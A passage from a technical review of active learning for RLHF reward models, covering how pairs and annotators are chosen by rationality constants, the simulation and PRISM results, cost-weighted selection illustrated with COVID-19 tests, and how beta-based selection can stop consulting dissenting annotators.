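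Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the pair and the annotator together. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, and each annotator has a separate β for each topic. The algorithm keeps a matrix H that adds up the information collected so far about the weights. For every available pair and annotator it computes

β²p(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z,

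where z is the difference in features between the two answers. The second factor is large if earlier comparisons say little about that combination of features. The algorithm picks the highest score, asks the question and updates the weights. This makes the determinant of H grow as fast as possible at each step, which shrinks the region of plausible weights.

Liu and colleagues prove that the annotator with the highest β is not always the most informative. They note in their proof that β² rises with β while p(1 − p) can fall, and the peak at 2.4 shows that the fall can outweigh the rise. They conclude that developers should not ask only lawyers and judges about legal questions. That goes further than the theorem, which supports asking a non-lawyer only on pairs where the lawyers hardly ever err.

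The simulation had 20 annotators, each with a β for every topic drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. Each method chose 1,000 comparisons from 10,000 candidate pairs.

| Choice of pair | Choice of annotator | Average error in the reward weights |
|---|---|---|
| By the algorithm | By the algorithm | 1.25 |
| By the algorithm | At random | 1.48 |
| At random | By the algorithm | 2.16 |
| At random | At random | 3.30 |

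Choosing the pair mattered more than choosing the annotator, and choosing both worked best. But even the best estimates were poor relative to the true weight vector, which has length 1.12.

The comparison doesn't include a method that always asks the annotator with the highest β, which would probably have done about as well. The average reward gap in this simulation works out to about 0.26, so an annotator with β = 2 was right only about 63 percent of the time on a typical pair. On almost every candidate pair, the most consistent annotator was also the most informative. In another test, the algorithm did better when β ranged from 0 to 3 than when it ranged from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the wider choice of annotators, but the wider range also included annotators who were more consistent.

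### How far the methods have met real annotators

Of these four studies, only Liu and colleagues' used human judgments. They sorted PRISM's annotators into 14 groups and its questions into 22 topics, estimated a β for each combination, and allowed each method 5,000 comparisons. They then used the resulting reward models to pick the best of the two to four answers that people had scored for each question.

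| Method | Average human score, batches of 50 | Average human score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses pair and annotator | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Chooses annotator only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Chooses pair only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Random | 68.7 | 69.3 |

The joint method beat random choice by 0.5 to 1 point, a small but statistically significant difference. Choosing only the annotator beat random choice with the smaller batches but not the larger ones.

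PRISM is a finished dataset, so the researchers did not send new questions to the people their algorithm favoured. They estimated the constants before the selection began, and the budget does not seem to include the data this required. They also fixed every group's β at 1 on the first topic. Fixing it for one group would have been enough to set the unit, but fixing it for all 14 assumes that the groups are equally consistent on that topic, which is a narrower form of the equal-rationality assumption.

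Another experiment used three language models as annotators on two other datasets. Each model's constants for five topics had to add up to 10, so the models could differ in which topics they judged well but not in their average consistency.

### When answers have different prices

A less consistent annotator may be worth asking because their answers cost less. On close pairs, an answer gives about β²/4 of information about the gap in reward, and the evidence about which option is better also grows with β². An annotator with half the β is therefore better value only if each answer costs less than a quarter as much.

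*Active teacher selection for reward learning* applies its planner to a simulated vaccine trial in which the "annotators" are three COVID-19 tests. The next table compares the tests on a patient with a cough and a patient with a fever, whose utilities differ by Δ = 2.5. Each answer shifts the log-odds between the two possible orders by βΔ, and the shift is in the right direction with probability p. The average shift therefore measures how much evidence an answer gives about the order.

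| Test | Price | β | Information about the gap per $100 | Average shift in log-odds per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | $1.20 | 0.36 | 2.2 | 32 |
| Antigen test | $42 | 1.32 | 0.14 | 7 |
| RT-PCR test | $62 | 2.54 | 0.02 | 10 |

The survey is the best value for both purposes, but per answer, the RT-PCR test gives the most evidence about the order and the antigen test gives the most information about the gap.

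In the simulation, the planner identified the best vaccine with few expensive tests. The fixed-schedule methods also identified it but spent much more on testing. A program that chose vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward than the planner because it had no testing costs, but it never learned which vaccine was best.

The constants came from published accuracy figures, but their scale is doubtful. A β of 2.54 means the RT-PCR test is right 93 percent of the time at a gap of 1. In this task, though, a healthy patient and one with a fever differ by 7.5. At that gap the RT-PCR test practically never errs, and even the survey is right 94 percent of the time, so the simulation probably makes all three tests too reliable.

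### People the system stops asking

All of these selection methods assume that annotators share one reward function. If they do not, choosing annotators by β can make an earlier mistake permanent. For example, a model with one constant per person gives a fitted β of 0 to the annotators who agree with the majority about recipes and oppose it on politics. Their score under the information formula is 0 for every question, so the system never asks them again and collects no answers that could correct the estimate.

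A separate β for each topic, as in the model of Liu and colleagues, only narrows the problem. That model does not allow negative constants, so these annotators would keep a high β on recipes and get a β of 0 on politics. The system would keep asking them about recipes but stop asking about politics, the subject on which they disagree. If the model allowed negative constants, the system would ask them about politics as often as anyone else, because the score depends on β², but it would count their answers in reverse.

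*Active teacher selection* warns that biased estimates of β could lead a system to ask some groups too rarely, and suggests fairness constraints and audits. A developer could also send every annotator a fixed share of randomly chosen questions, some of them repeated, whatever their estimated β. This would be somewhat less efficient, but if a consistent person had a fitted β of 0, their answers could correct the estimate.
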